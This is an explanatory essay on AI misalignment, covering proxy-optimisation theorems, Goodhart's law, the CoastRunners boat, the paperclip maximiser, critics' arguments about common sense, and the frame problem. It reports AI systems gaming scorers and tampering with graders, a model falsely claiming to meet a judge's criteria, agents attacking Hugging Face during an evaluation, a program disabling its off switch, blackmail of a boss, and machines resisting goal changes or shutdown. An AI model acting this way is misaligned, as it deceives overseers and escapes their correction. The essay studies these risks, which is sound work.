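Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. In their model, the world has *L* attributes, and a human wants more of each. A constraint limits how much of them the world can contain at once, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy goal that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

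They first prove that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled down.

An attribute at its floor may not be a disaster, as the roads and parks showed. The main theorem gives the exact condition under which it can be as bad as one likes. Write *U*(*s*) for the value of a state *s* to the human and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 for the constraint. The condition is that for every number *u*, the set

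$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. The condition holds if and only if the following is true. Name any level of misery *u*, any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes but leaves at least one out, and any attribute that it leaves out. If that attribute's floor is low enough, a robot that fully optimises the proxy will bring the human's value down to *u* or below.

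Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Well-being is very hard to measure, so they tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. In the calculation, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it began. The same happens for every other pair of attributes the designers could have chosen. The early rise could mislead them, because a short enough trial would look like a success. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, like Russell, believe that real platforms have harmed people by optimising clicks and engagement, but this example uses invented numbers and does not establish that.

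Several of the theorem's assumptions fail in practice:

- Real systems do not optimise forever. They run out of time, money or permission, and most banks would refuse the town's program long before it had borrowed 88 million.
- People change goals that are working badly. The theorem assumes that the human sets the proxy once and then only watches.
- Many omitted things have a harmless floor. If a hospital's scheduling program ignores the flowers in the lobby, the worst outcome is no flowers.
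- Training does not produce perfect optimisers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained system does not fully satisfy even the objective it was trained on, quite apart from whether that objective matches what people want.
- A real proxy often carries some information about what it leaves out. A shop's sales figures do not mention satisfaction, but unhappy customers buy less.

Goodhart's law says that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the proxy, the measure a machine is given to pursue, as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, choosing the options with the highest scores does little harm. If enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, the top-scoring options are mostly ones with enormous errors, and beyond some point a higher score goes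 with a worse result. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) likewise separates cases where maximizing the proxy maximizes the true goal from cases where it minimizes the true goal. A flawed proxy can therefore be safe to maximize, but to know that it is, people would have to know how large its errors get in rare cases they may never have seen.

The theorem is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary program will do. It is better evidence that a more capable optimiser won't necessarily serve people better, since greater skill makes outcomes worse when its conditions hold.

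### The paperclip maker

The best-known example of such an omission is an extreme one from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team of programmers might create one by making a big mistake in its goal system. It would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In Russell's terms, the objective depends on only one variable (*k* = 1), and the omitted variables include everyone's life.

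Bostrom chose the paperclip goal because it is arbitrary, to show that a machine's goals need not resemble human ones. He was not predicting that anyone would build such a machine, though people sometimes read the story that way or object that nobody would choose such a stupid goal. The same essay describes a less silly outcome, a "false utopia" that people today might judge desirable but that has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing. This outcome is more worrying for anyone who plans to write goals carefully, because they could check the goal and still miss the mistake.

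The machine in the paperclip story could do its damage without understanding what paperclips are for. The story does assume that the machine has enough skill and reach to turn a planet into paperclips, and most of the argument about existential risk is about whether anyone could build such a machine.

### A boat that went in circles

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, watched a program exploit the scoring system of a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They were using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim.

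According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

The program was good at scoring points but had no concept of a race. A child who had never seen the game would probably guess from the track and the other boats that the goal was to reach the end. Because every human player makes that guess, the designers didn't notice they were relying on it.

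The targets were meant to get players round the course, but the score rewarded hitting the targets themselves. This is a slightly different mistake from leaving something out. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, used the boat to explain that such intermediate rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means that each position on the course has a value, and the program earns only the change in value when it moves. A boat that returned to where it started would then have earned nothing in total.

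*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a small mathematical model to show that a proxy reward can fail even when it rewards the real goal far more than anything else. In the model, the agent gets a large reward for reaching the goal but then spends a long time in a state that gives little reward. If the proxy also gives a small reward for staying at an intermediate step, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there, so it never goes on to the goal.

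Newer systems still exploit their scores, though at very different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave language models tasks with tools and found exploits in 0 percent of cases for two Claude models and up to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3, a sibling of R1-Zero without its reinforcement learning, had a rate of only 0.6 percent on the same test. That fits the idea that training harder on a score teaches a model to pursue the score, but the comparison involves only one pair of models, and the survey warns against pooling such rates across tasks.

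In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, fourteen models attempted an exploit in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3 percent. Some tried to alter the grading system, but none raised a score that way because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. Attempts to exploit gaps in the tasks earned a little credit until the testers set those scores to zero. Protecting the grader well evidently helps a great deal, but a measure of something like community well-being is harder to protect.

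### Proposed remedies

OpenAI suggested several ways to keep a boat on course. A program could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could judge its runs, and a little of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or it could train on many games and infer a "common sense" reward, since most racing games are about finishing. But OpenAI noted that this inference could go wrong, because a program trained on racing games, where driving off the road brings only a small penalty, might treat it as equally minor when much more is at stake.

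Feedback can also become a new proxy for the goal. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a language model trained with rewards from an automated judge, which marked its answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the model increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria even when the derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could give these answers high marks. The researchers regraded these answers with a stricter prompt that gave no credit for the claim alone and required the judge to quote supporting text.

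**Uncertainty about the goal.** Russell wants to replace what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective. A common proposal is to leave the machine unsure what people want, so that it has a reason to find out. The town budget shows how this could work. Suppose the program thinks there is a probability *p* that the residents care about the reserve. It then maximises

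$$\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b} + p\,c$$

If *p* is 0.5, the machine puts 1 million each into roads and parks and keeps 10 million in reserve, for a true value of 12. If *p* is 0.1, this small doubt reduces the damage but does not prevent it, because the machine still borrows 38 million and the true value is −28.

Doubt helps much more if the program can ask. With *p* at 0.1, it expects a score of 6.2 if it acts on its own guess. If it asks first and waits for an answer, it expects about 14 on average, from 12.5 if the reserve matters and 14.1 if it does not (assuming it can still borrow up to 88 million). The same reasoning favors leaving an off switch alone if the program expects people to use it only when the program is making a mistake. None of this happens when *p* is zero, because the program then gives no weight to the possibility that people care about what was left out of its goal. Designers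 are also most likely to make omissions of this kind.

Instead of working out everything people value, designers could penalize the program for changing things it has no instructions about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot leaves every attribute omitted from its proxy unchanged, and the proxy values the rest correctly, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. For example, a town program that had to leave the reserve at 4 million could still improve a split of 1 million for roads and 7 million for parks. Changing it to 4 million each would raise the true value from about 7.6 to 8.

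Nobody has a complete list of the things a machine should leave alone, so designers cannot write them all into its goal. Some researchers therefore propose penalizing the machine for change in general, for instance for any difference between the world with the machine and the world as it would have been without it. But almost anything useful changes the world, and a vaccine that prevents a million deaths changes it more than a small fire does. The penalty needs some measure of which changes matter, so designers still face part of the original problem.

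*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues for a limit in principle on how hard anyone should optimise a general-purpose system, because nobody can rule out that optimising for a proxy becomes harmful past some point. Limiting the strategies a system can choose from also helps. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two reward functions unhackable if improving the score on one can never lower the score on the other. If a system may choose any strategy, including random mixtures, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them gives every strategy the same score and so offers no guidance. If the system must choose from a finite list of strategies, useful unhackable pairs always exist.

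Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prefer to let the robot work in short stretches and have people revise its goal between stretches. At each review, people name the attributes that matter most. In the town, another million is worth about 1 in the reserve and only about 0.25 in roads or parks, so the council would name the reserve. The program would shift money there until the council stopped it, when a little more money was worth as much in roads or parks as in the reserve. If the program drew equally on both, that would happen with a quarter of a million in each, which is the best possible split.

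This works only if the robot reduces the omitted attributes no more than its gains require. Without that assumption, it could do unlimited harm in any period, however short, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The robot must also work slowly enough for people to review the results, because, as Wiener worried, machines can outpace their owners. Finally, people must remain able to change the goal. Bostrom's paperclip maker would resist this because it would make fewer paperclips with a different goal.

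## Whether a machine clever enough to be dangerous would know better

Bostrom's paperclip maker can outwit the whole human race, yet it carries out a plan that its makers obviously did not want. Many critics find this combination absurd. Yampolskiy (2012) named the puzzle in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* "Singularity" is a popular word for the point at which machines design ever cleverer machines and surpass people. The paradox is that people fear these superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense".

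Yampolskiy's example is an order to "make all people happy". Any person knows that this roughly means health, money, loving relationships and so on. A machine might instead comply by killing everyone, which would leave nobody unhappy. It could also lobotomise everyone, give them a daily cocktail of drugs, or have surgeons fix a permanent smile on every face because happy people smile. In the example, the machine compares these methods only by speed and cost. Yampolskiy concludes that it clearly lacks common sense.

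That diagnosis may be wrong. To lobotomise everyone, a machine would have to know a great deal about brains, hospitals and how people resist. It would then probably also know that nobody who gives such an order wants a lobotomy. Sceptics therefore argue that a machine that knows too little about people cannot overpower them, and that one that knows enough would see that its plan was wrong and drop it. The argument needs both claims, and the second is much harder to defend.

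### Whether general intelligence can come without common sense

In the 2019 newspaper article *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell criticizes an example of Russell's. Russell imagines a superintelligent climate control system that is given the job of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell thinks this machine is incoherent, because it is supposed to have more general wisdom and social skill than any person, yet it follows its instruction completely literally.

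In her view, human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, and nobody can easily separate its reasoning from its emotions, desires and sense of self. If engineers ever built a generally intelligent machine, they could not simply insert a goal. Its goals would develop along with its other qualities as it lived in human society, and its common sense, values and social judgment would temper how it pursued them. She believes general intelligence cannot exist without these qualities, though she says she can't prove it.

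She also doubts that a thinking machine would keep a computer's speed and precision, and borrows an argument from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. A person's neurons carry out complex calculations all the time, but the person can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill. A thinking computer might likewise be unable to use its own circuits for arithmetic. This is a good reason not to assume that such a machine would calculate perfectly on its own, but it could still use a calculator, as people do.

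Mitchell's main claim covers both knowledge and values, and she is probably right about knowledge. People would soon stop a climate machine that didn't know they defend themselves. As evidence that the right values come with this knowledge, she points to humans, who share an evolutionary history and grow up among other people. Even in humans the link is loose, since swindlers understand people and still cheat them. It might be looser still in a machine built differently.

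Her article also concerns only machines with general intelligence, which she thought were many decades away, if not centuries. Her more recent warning about giving AI systems a bank account suggests that a system might do serious damage without meeting her standard.

### A machine that will not doubt itself

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore makes a different charge of incoherence. The title of his 2014 paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, refers to a story in which an all-powerful computer, told to maximise human pleasure, puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argues that we would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

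He takes up an older dispute between Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky imagined a neural network that learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces. If a superintelligent machine used this network to score its plans, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

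But the machine could contain one part that makes plans and another that scores them. The planner may be able to tell a smiley face from a person, but if the scorer gives smiley faces full marks, the planner will produce them, much as a student who knows that the examiner marks by length will write a long essay.

Loosemore suggests adding "checking code", which would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they meant. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea but warned that a machine with the goal of satisfying its programmers might satisfy them most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore objects that a machine required to ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone. In Yudkowsky's story, the machine skips this step because that is more efficient, but nothing forces engineers to put efficiency first.

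He is right that the designers decide the order of priorities, and this is a good answer to anyone who thinks the disaster is inevitable. But people also have to write the checking code, and they can make mistakes in it. They would have to define which actions need approval and what counts as putting pressure on the person who approves them.

Loosemore mainly criticizes a design in which a machine builds up its beliefs by formal logic and picks the action with the highest expected score. He thinks the disaster stories give this machine a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", meaning that it never reconsiders a conclusion. Yet a superintelligent machine would know that its concepts have vague edges, that new information can overturn old beliefs, and that it often has to cut a search short, so it would know that its reasoning can fail. If its programmers told it that the drip resulted from such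 a failure, it would have to ignore overwhelming evidence to go on.

In the version that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published, he adds that a machine that ignores inconvenient evidence about the drip has probably ignored such evidence on many other occasions, and that it is hard to see how it could have become superintelligent that way.

This argument works against a machine that is wrong about the facts. Suppose a machine's score is the number of smiling faces, and it predicts that operating on a million people will produce a million smiles. If a surgeon tells it that half the operations will fail, it should lower its prediction to 500,000. But the prediction stays at a million if its programmers say they never wanted anyone to have surgery. The machine can accept everything they say about their intentions without contradicting itself, because its score doesn't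 depend on those intentions.

If the machine's goal is instead to do what the programmers meant, and smiles are only a clue to that, the programmers' protest is strong evidence that the plan will score badly. A machine that ignored the protest would be reasoning poorly, as Loosemore says. His argument therefore supports Russell's proposal to keep machines unsure about what people want, but it does not show that a machine with a fixed proxy goal would find anything to correct.

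Loosemore would prefer machines in which many weak constraints act together, so that no single goal statement can control what the machine does. He points out that nobody has built a generally intelligent machine of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion people already have minds of the kind he prefers. Today's language models are somewhat closer to his preferred design, since they are neural networks and nobody writes their goals as logical statements. But people are a less reassuring example than he suggests, because some people have started wars.

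### Asking what admirable dead people would think

A machine would probably have to manipulate people to take over. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, points out that a master manipulator needs a good understanding of what people consider moral, because people are wary of anyone who seems to have no morals. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks understanding ethics as people now understand it is one of the easier problems in AI. A machine would need to solve it anyway to make sense of a story. He finds it hard to see what technical difficulty there would be in getting a machine that understands human morality to follow it.

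Davis proposes that the designers pick a group of admirable people who are now dead, have the machine learn about them from their biographies, and instruct it: "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people have to be dead because a machine might manipulate the preferences of living ones. Davis thinks this would work as a minimum standard, and that a machine that kept to it would not exterminate or enslave anyone. He does not offer it as a theory of ethics or as a guide to everyday decisions.

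The test's strengths are that it is easy to explain, resembles one way people acquire a moral sense, and refers to what people would think instead of a measurable substitute such as smiles. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* notes that *Superintelligence* itself favours fixing values by reference to something at a particular time. A reader's assessment, *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, says the test is not a terrible way to construct a morality for AI, but denies that it makes the rest of the discussion pointless.

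MIRI disputes that a machine would obey human morality just because it understood it. A person can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them, and a machine could likewise understand morality without becoming moral. It could manipulate people with that understanding alone. If it knew that people admire honesty, for example, it could take care to look honest.

The reply also considers how designers would install the rule. Suppose they want a machine to do what Gandhi would have wanted. If they write the rule before the machine is intelligent, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code themselves, and may get them wrong. If they wait until the machine is intelligent enough to work out what the words mean, they must already know that it will report its findings honestly and act on them. Either way, they have to solve part of the problem without the machine's help.

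Davis objects that Bostrom assumes engineers will solve computer vision, which is very hard, but not ethics. MIRI answers that progress in vision is easier to recognize, because people mostly agree about what is in a picture but disagree about moral questions. A failure in ethics also need not make a machine less powerful. A robot can go on working after it mistakes a cruel act for a kind one, whereas mistaking a wall for a door will keep it out of the next room.

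Davis's other precautions do not depend on the machine's morals. He wants conventional, well-understood programs to run power grids and nuclear weapons. He would never give a program unlimited use of the world's resources for a task, and he would put an off switch inside every robot where the robot cannot reach it. These precautions limit a machine's authority, so they help whether it misunderstands people or understands them and pursues something else. But the off switch is less reliable on Davis's own premise that the machine is a master manipulator, because it might talk its operators out of using the switch.

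### Whether a machine would reconsider its goal

So far the sceptics have asked whether a machine would understand other people's wishes. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon ask whether it would question its own. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the usual argument for existential risk to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
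2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Bostrom calls the second premise the orthogonality thesis, by analogy with two axes on a graph along which a point can move independently. Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, the kind people have but to a greater degree, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If they are right, the argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises.

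They then try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. If it means general intelligence in both premises, the second premise becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that an enjoyable game matters more than winning, and lose on purpose. A machine that greatly exceeded people in every kind of thinking should be able to do the same.

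If intelligence is instrumental in both premises, the first premise becomes doubtful. Programs already play Go better than any human being, but they pose no danger because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about its electricity supply and its opponent's weaknesses. Müller and Cannon imagine an improved version that works out that it cannot win if people turn it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. In stories about AI risk, the program can reach these conclusions but never the conclusion that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary.

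Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider changing its goal but would have no reason to do so. It needs a standard to decide whether one goal is better than another, and until it changes its goal, its only standard is that goal. A paperclip maker that considers preserving ecosystems instead will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each leads to, and keeping the old goal nearly always leads to more.

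Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, the more powerful machine offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The paperclip maker completely rewrites its goal because it works out that accepting will lead to more paperclips, which is what its old goal required.

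He also distinguishes the ability to consider a claim from the ability to conclude that it is true. A very intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely than a stupid one to believe it. To a machine that cares only about Go, "bad" means fewer wins. If killing everyone would leave the number of wins unchanged, the machine will correctly conclude that killing everyone would not be bad in that sense. Häggström grants that this argument defines "bad" by the machine's own goal, and that objective moral truths, if there are any, would leave some of the issue unsettled.

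Philosophers disagree about whether knowing a moral truth is enough to motivate someone to act on it. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, and Hume denied this. Müller and Cannon think that anyone whose argument relies on a machine with moral insight but no moral motivation has to show that such a machine is possible.

Häggström's mechanism is convincing for a machine that judges everything by one fixed goal, but it doesn't show that machines in general will have such a goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maker could not see that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips and change its goal, Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its real goal. That may be a fair way to use the word "goal", but it makes the claim true by definition, so we can't use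 it to predict how any particular machine will behave. People often reflect on their goals because those goals conflict, and a machine with conflicting goals might too.

But even if a machine reconsiders its goals, it may not arrive at human ethics. Müller and Cannon allow that a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction was the best outcome, although they do not advocate that view. Davis worries about this possibility, and mentions the king in *Gulliver's Travels* who decides that people are vermin after hearing about human history. Davis would feel safer with a machine that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out its own. He wants to prevent the free reflection that Müller and Cannon expect from a general intelligence.

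Müller and Cannon claim only to have found a gap in one argument for existential risk. They accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

### Systems that learn from human writing

Much of this debate predates large language models, which have changed one part of it. In its dilemma about Gandhi, MIRI assumed that designers would have to give a machine its values either before it understood people or after it had become too powerful to trust. A language model starts by learning to predict a vast amount of human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that this plausibly gives it many human-like concepts very early, including "helpfulness" and "honesty". Designers can then shape its behaviour while it has some grasp of what they mean and is still too weak to resist.

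This may let a system acquire goals and understanding together. When trainers reward a model for helpful answers, it already has an idea of help from its earlier training on text, and the rewards may simply strengthen its tendency to act on that idea. If the builders of Yampolskiy's happiness machine had started from such a model, they would not have needed to define happiness in code. Current chatbots seldom interpret ordinary requests with the absurd literalness he describes.

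But human writing also describes flatterers and con men, so the model learns those concepts too. If the trainers reward whatever looks helpful to them, an honest adviser and a skilled flatterer will earn the same reward whenever the trainers can't tell them apart. Training may then strengthen either tendency, or a mixture.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* grants that a system can know what these concepts mean without being motivated by them, and cites the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care". Training on human text makes it much more likely that a system knows what the concepts mean. Whether they also motivate it depends on what later training rewards, and can only be found out by looking at its behaviour.

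### Models that know they are exploiting the score

One way to tell whether an AI system misbehaves from ignorance or indifference is to ask it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in 2025 that some models had gained marks on its tasks by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the work as intended. When researchers asked, the models answered that users would not want this.

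The program that steered the boat in CoastRunners could not have given such an answer, but these models had the relevant knowledge, or could at least produce it on request. That counts against the view that a system exploits its score only because it doesn't know what people meant, and it makes Davis's step from understanding to obedience look harder than he thought.

The answers do not show what happened inside the models while they worked. Asking whether users would approve hints that something was wrong, and a model might answer correctly without having used that knowledge when it chose what to do. People also get absorbed in a task and see only afterwards that they cut a corner. If the models did the same, a reminder at the right moment might help, but it would do much less if the model considered the user's wishes and still put the score first.

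Exploiting the scorer can also make it hard to judge how competent a model is, because the result may depend on whether successes obtained by cheating count. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. The size of that range doesn't show how often the model cheated, since a few long tasks can shift such an estimate a great deal.

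The consequences can reach beyond the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, apparently in large part to learn how the scorer worked.

### When more understanding would help

To find out whether a harmful machine needs more understanding, we can imagine giving it the knowledge it was missing and changing nothing else. If it then chooses a harmless plan, more understanding was what it needed, but if it chooses the same plan, it needs a different goal or less authority.

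When a satnav sent a van onto the Broomway, its goal of finding a drivable road was good enough, but it needed more understanding. Many accidents are like this, and in these cases critics who complain that machines are too dumb are right about the remedy.

Even a perfect understanding of what a race is for would not have stopped the boat in CoastRunners from circling, because the targets would still have been worth the same number of points. The paperclip maker and the town's budget program would not change their plans either. More knowledge could even make them more dangerous, because they would be better at predicting who might try to stop them. A smile-maximising machine that understood people would keep its plan secret, whereas a crude one would probably fail at the first hospital where it tried its plan.

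A machine whose goal is to do what people want can still misunderstand them. If someone tells a household assistant to clear out an old computer, it may delete the only copies of the family photographs because it doesn't know there are no others. Knowing this would prevent the harm, since the assistant's goal gives it a reason to use the knowledge. Likewise, a machine that followed Davis's test might misjudge what Gandhi would have thought of a technology he never saw, but it would make fewer such mistakes the more it understood about him.

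Misuse needs a different remedy. A program that understands its user perfectly and does exactly what he wants will be very useful to a swindler, and more common sense will help it choose more convincing lies. Either the program needs a goal that also gives weight to his victims' interests, so that it refuses to help, or someone has to limit what it can do for him.

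## How much understanding dangerous competence requires

A swindler who uses a program can supply much of the information it needs about his victims. A machine that planned harm by itself would have no such help. Some critics think that without common sense it could never carry out much of its plan, and that this protects people whatever its goal is. Whether they are right depends on what such a machine would be unable to do. AI researchers found part of the answer in the 1960s, when they tried to make robots plan simple actions.

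### The robots and the bomb

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the *frame problem* in 1969. Dennett (1984) explained it to philosophers in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots.

A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but it had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

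The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has just started to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels when the bomb explodes. So the designers build R2D1, which can identify irrelevant implications and has orders to ignore them. R2D1 sits outside the room while the bomb ticks. When the designers shout at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, each of which it has to list.

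The story covers two problems of different difficulty, and McCarthy and Hayes had the narrower one in mind. In it, a programmer describes a robot's world in logical sentences and wants the robot to deduce what will be true after it acts. The programmer has to state both what each action changes and what it leaves alone, for example that a blue block is still blue after the robot moves it. A robot that keeps track of 200 features and has 50 possible actions could need 10,000 such rules, nearly all of them for features that the action doesn't change. A single rule that blue things stay blue would not work, because one of the actions may be painting.

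Some programmers have the robot assume that an action changes only what its description mentions. But then a robot that carries a plate from the kitchen to the table will repeat R1's mistake and treat the turkey on the plate as still in the kitchen.

A better remedy is *non-monotonic* reasoning, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, as it never can in ordinary deductive logic. Someone who hears a puzzle about crossing a river in a small boat assumes that the boat has oars and that there is no bridge nearby, but will drop either assumption if they learn otherwise. McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, wrote that formalising this kind of reasoning had essentially solved the frame problem, and he wanted to keep the name for the narrow problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* also calls the technical version "more-or-less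 solved".

Dennett was more interested in a broader problem, which Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to what is relevant in a given context. More knowledge does not solve this problem. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of everything its action might cause, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the others before the bomb goes off. McCarthy answered that a store of facts also needs a mechanism for reasoning from them to a decision, but he admitted that no general program for such reasoning existed.

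Lormand (1998) writes in *Frame Problem* that philosophers have stretched the term "frame problem" to cover objections to computer models of the mind that are only superficially connected with the original problem. Whatever the broader problem is called, a machine that could not pick out what was relevant would plan poorly.

An AI without common sense would not always be safe. The robots R1D1 and R2D1 never act, so they endanger only themselves. R1 does act, and it would have brought a bomb to anyone outside the room. But none of the three could carry out a long plan against people trying to stop it.

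Some programs do better by relying on stereotypes, like the one Schank's group wrote to answer questions about restaurants. A program with a stored script for a restaurant visit assumes that the usual things happen unless something contradicts it. Dennett thought that such programs do well while the world fits their stereotypes, but that when it doesn't, they behave like insects stuck in a routine. His example is a wasp that keeps rechecking its burrow until it collapses. People could defeat a machine like that by doing something its designers had not thought of.

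### Whether the frame problem limits what machines can do

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses the frame problem to argue against the standard case for existential risk. He begins by counting possibilities. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go in 30<sup>60</sup> (roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>) ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. In the world outside games and texts, there is no limit to what could happen next.

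No computer can examine all these possibilities, so an intelligent system needs some way to ignore most of them. Heylighen thinks values do this for living things. An animal spits out a bitter berry without needing to know anything about poison. Language models get a similar filter from human writing, which mixes people's knowledge with their values. A model asked to design a paperclip factory may suggest new materials, but Heylighen says it will never suggest human flesh, because its training makes that far too implausible as a next step.

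He argues that a machine that cared only about paperclips would have no such filter. To remove every obstacle to its plan, it would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots, software bugs and every living person. It would also have to consider how its precautions interact, since replacing wood with metal to keep out termites increases the risk of rust. He concludes that such a machine could almost certainly never become powerful enough to exterminate humanity.

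The argument shows that no machine can find the best possible plan by checking every plan one by one, but a plan can be dangerous without being the best. Deep Blue could not examine 10<sup>88</sup> games either, and it beat Kasparov by finding better moves than he did. Heylighen notes that shortcuts that work in chess may be useless elsewhere, which is certainly true of Deep Blue's. But the pumping station program did not need a list of all possible obstacles to find that its off switch was one that mattered and disable it.

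Heylighen also assumes that in learning what is relevant, a machine will learn what is right. But a model trained on human writing learns about con men as well as honest advisers. Heylighen himself describes a model that tries to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the boss, and he wants developers to train models not to do this. Blackmail is a harmful means to a harmless end, and a model would generate the idea because people so often write about it.

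Heylighen also argues that extra computing power brings less and less improvement in forecasts of complex systems such as societies, markets and the weather, because small disturbances can change what these systems do and reliable data about them are limited. He says no system could predict which person will commit which crime at which moment. This is a serious problem for any scheme that depends on knowing how millions of people will react over several years.

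But human generals and conspirators have the same problem, and some of them succeed. Dennett suggests that people plan rather sloppily and make up for it by checking their progress as they go, which a machine could do too. Wrecking a complex system also usually takes less foresight than steering it, just as an arsonist doesn't have to predict which houses will burn.

The frame problem is weak evidence for a permanent limit on AI. Dennett called it everyone's problem, because human brains also have to find what is relevant quickly. Nobody fully understands how brains do this, but they are physical systems and they usually succeed.

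### Competence without comprehension

Many things achieve difficult results with no grasp of what they are doing. In *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, Dennett (1995) recalls a videotape of small robots moving through a laboratory like a flock of birds. Their maker, Maja Matarić, remarked, "They're flocking, but that's not what they think they're doing." The robots had no representation of a flock. Similarly, Heylighen explains that a bacterium finds food without a map by changing direction whenever the food around it gets scarcer, which eventually takes it to where there is more.

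Natural selection, for example, produced echolocation in bats without any plan or knowledge of sound. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and useful variations accumulate.

The same process can defeat a far more intelligent opponent. An influenza virus has no model of the immune system. It copies itself inaccurately, and copies with surfaces that people's antibodies bind poorly spread further. After a few seasons, the virus has got past people's immune defences, and scientists who understand it very well have to update the vaccine.

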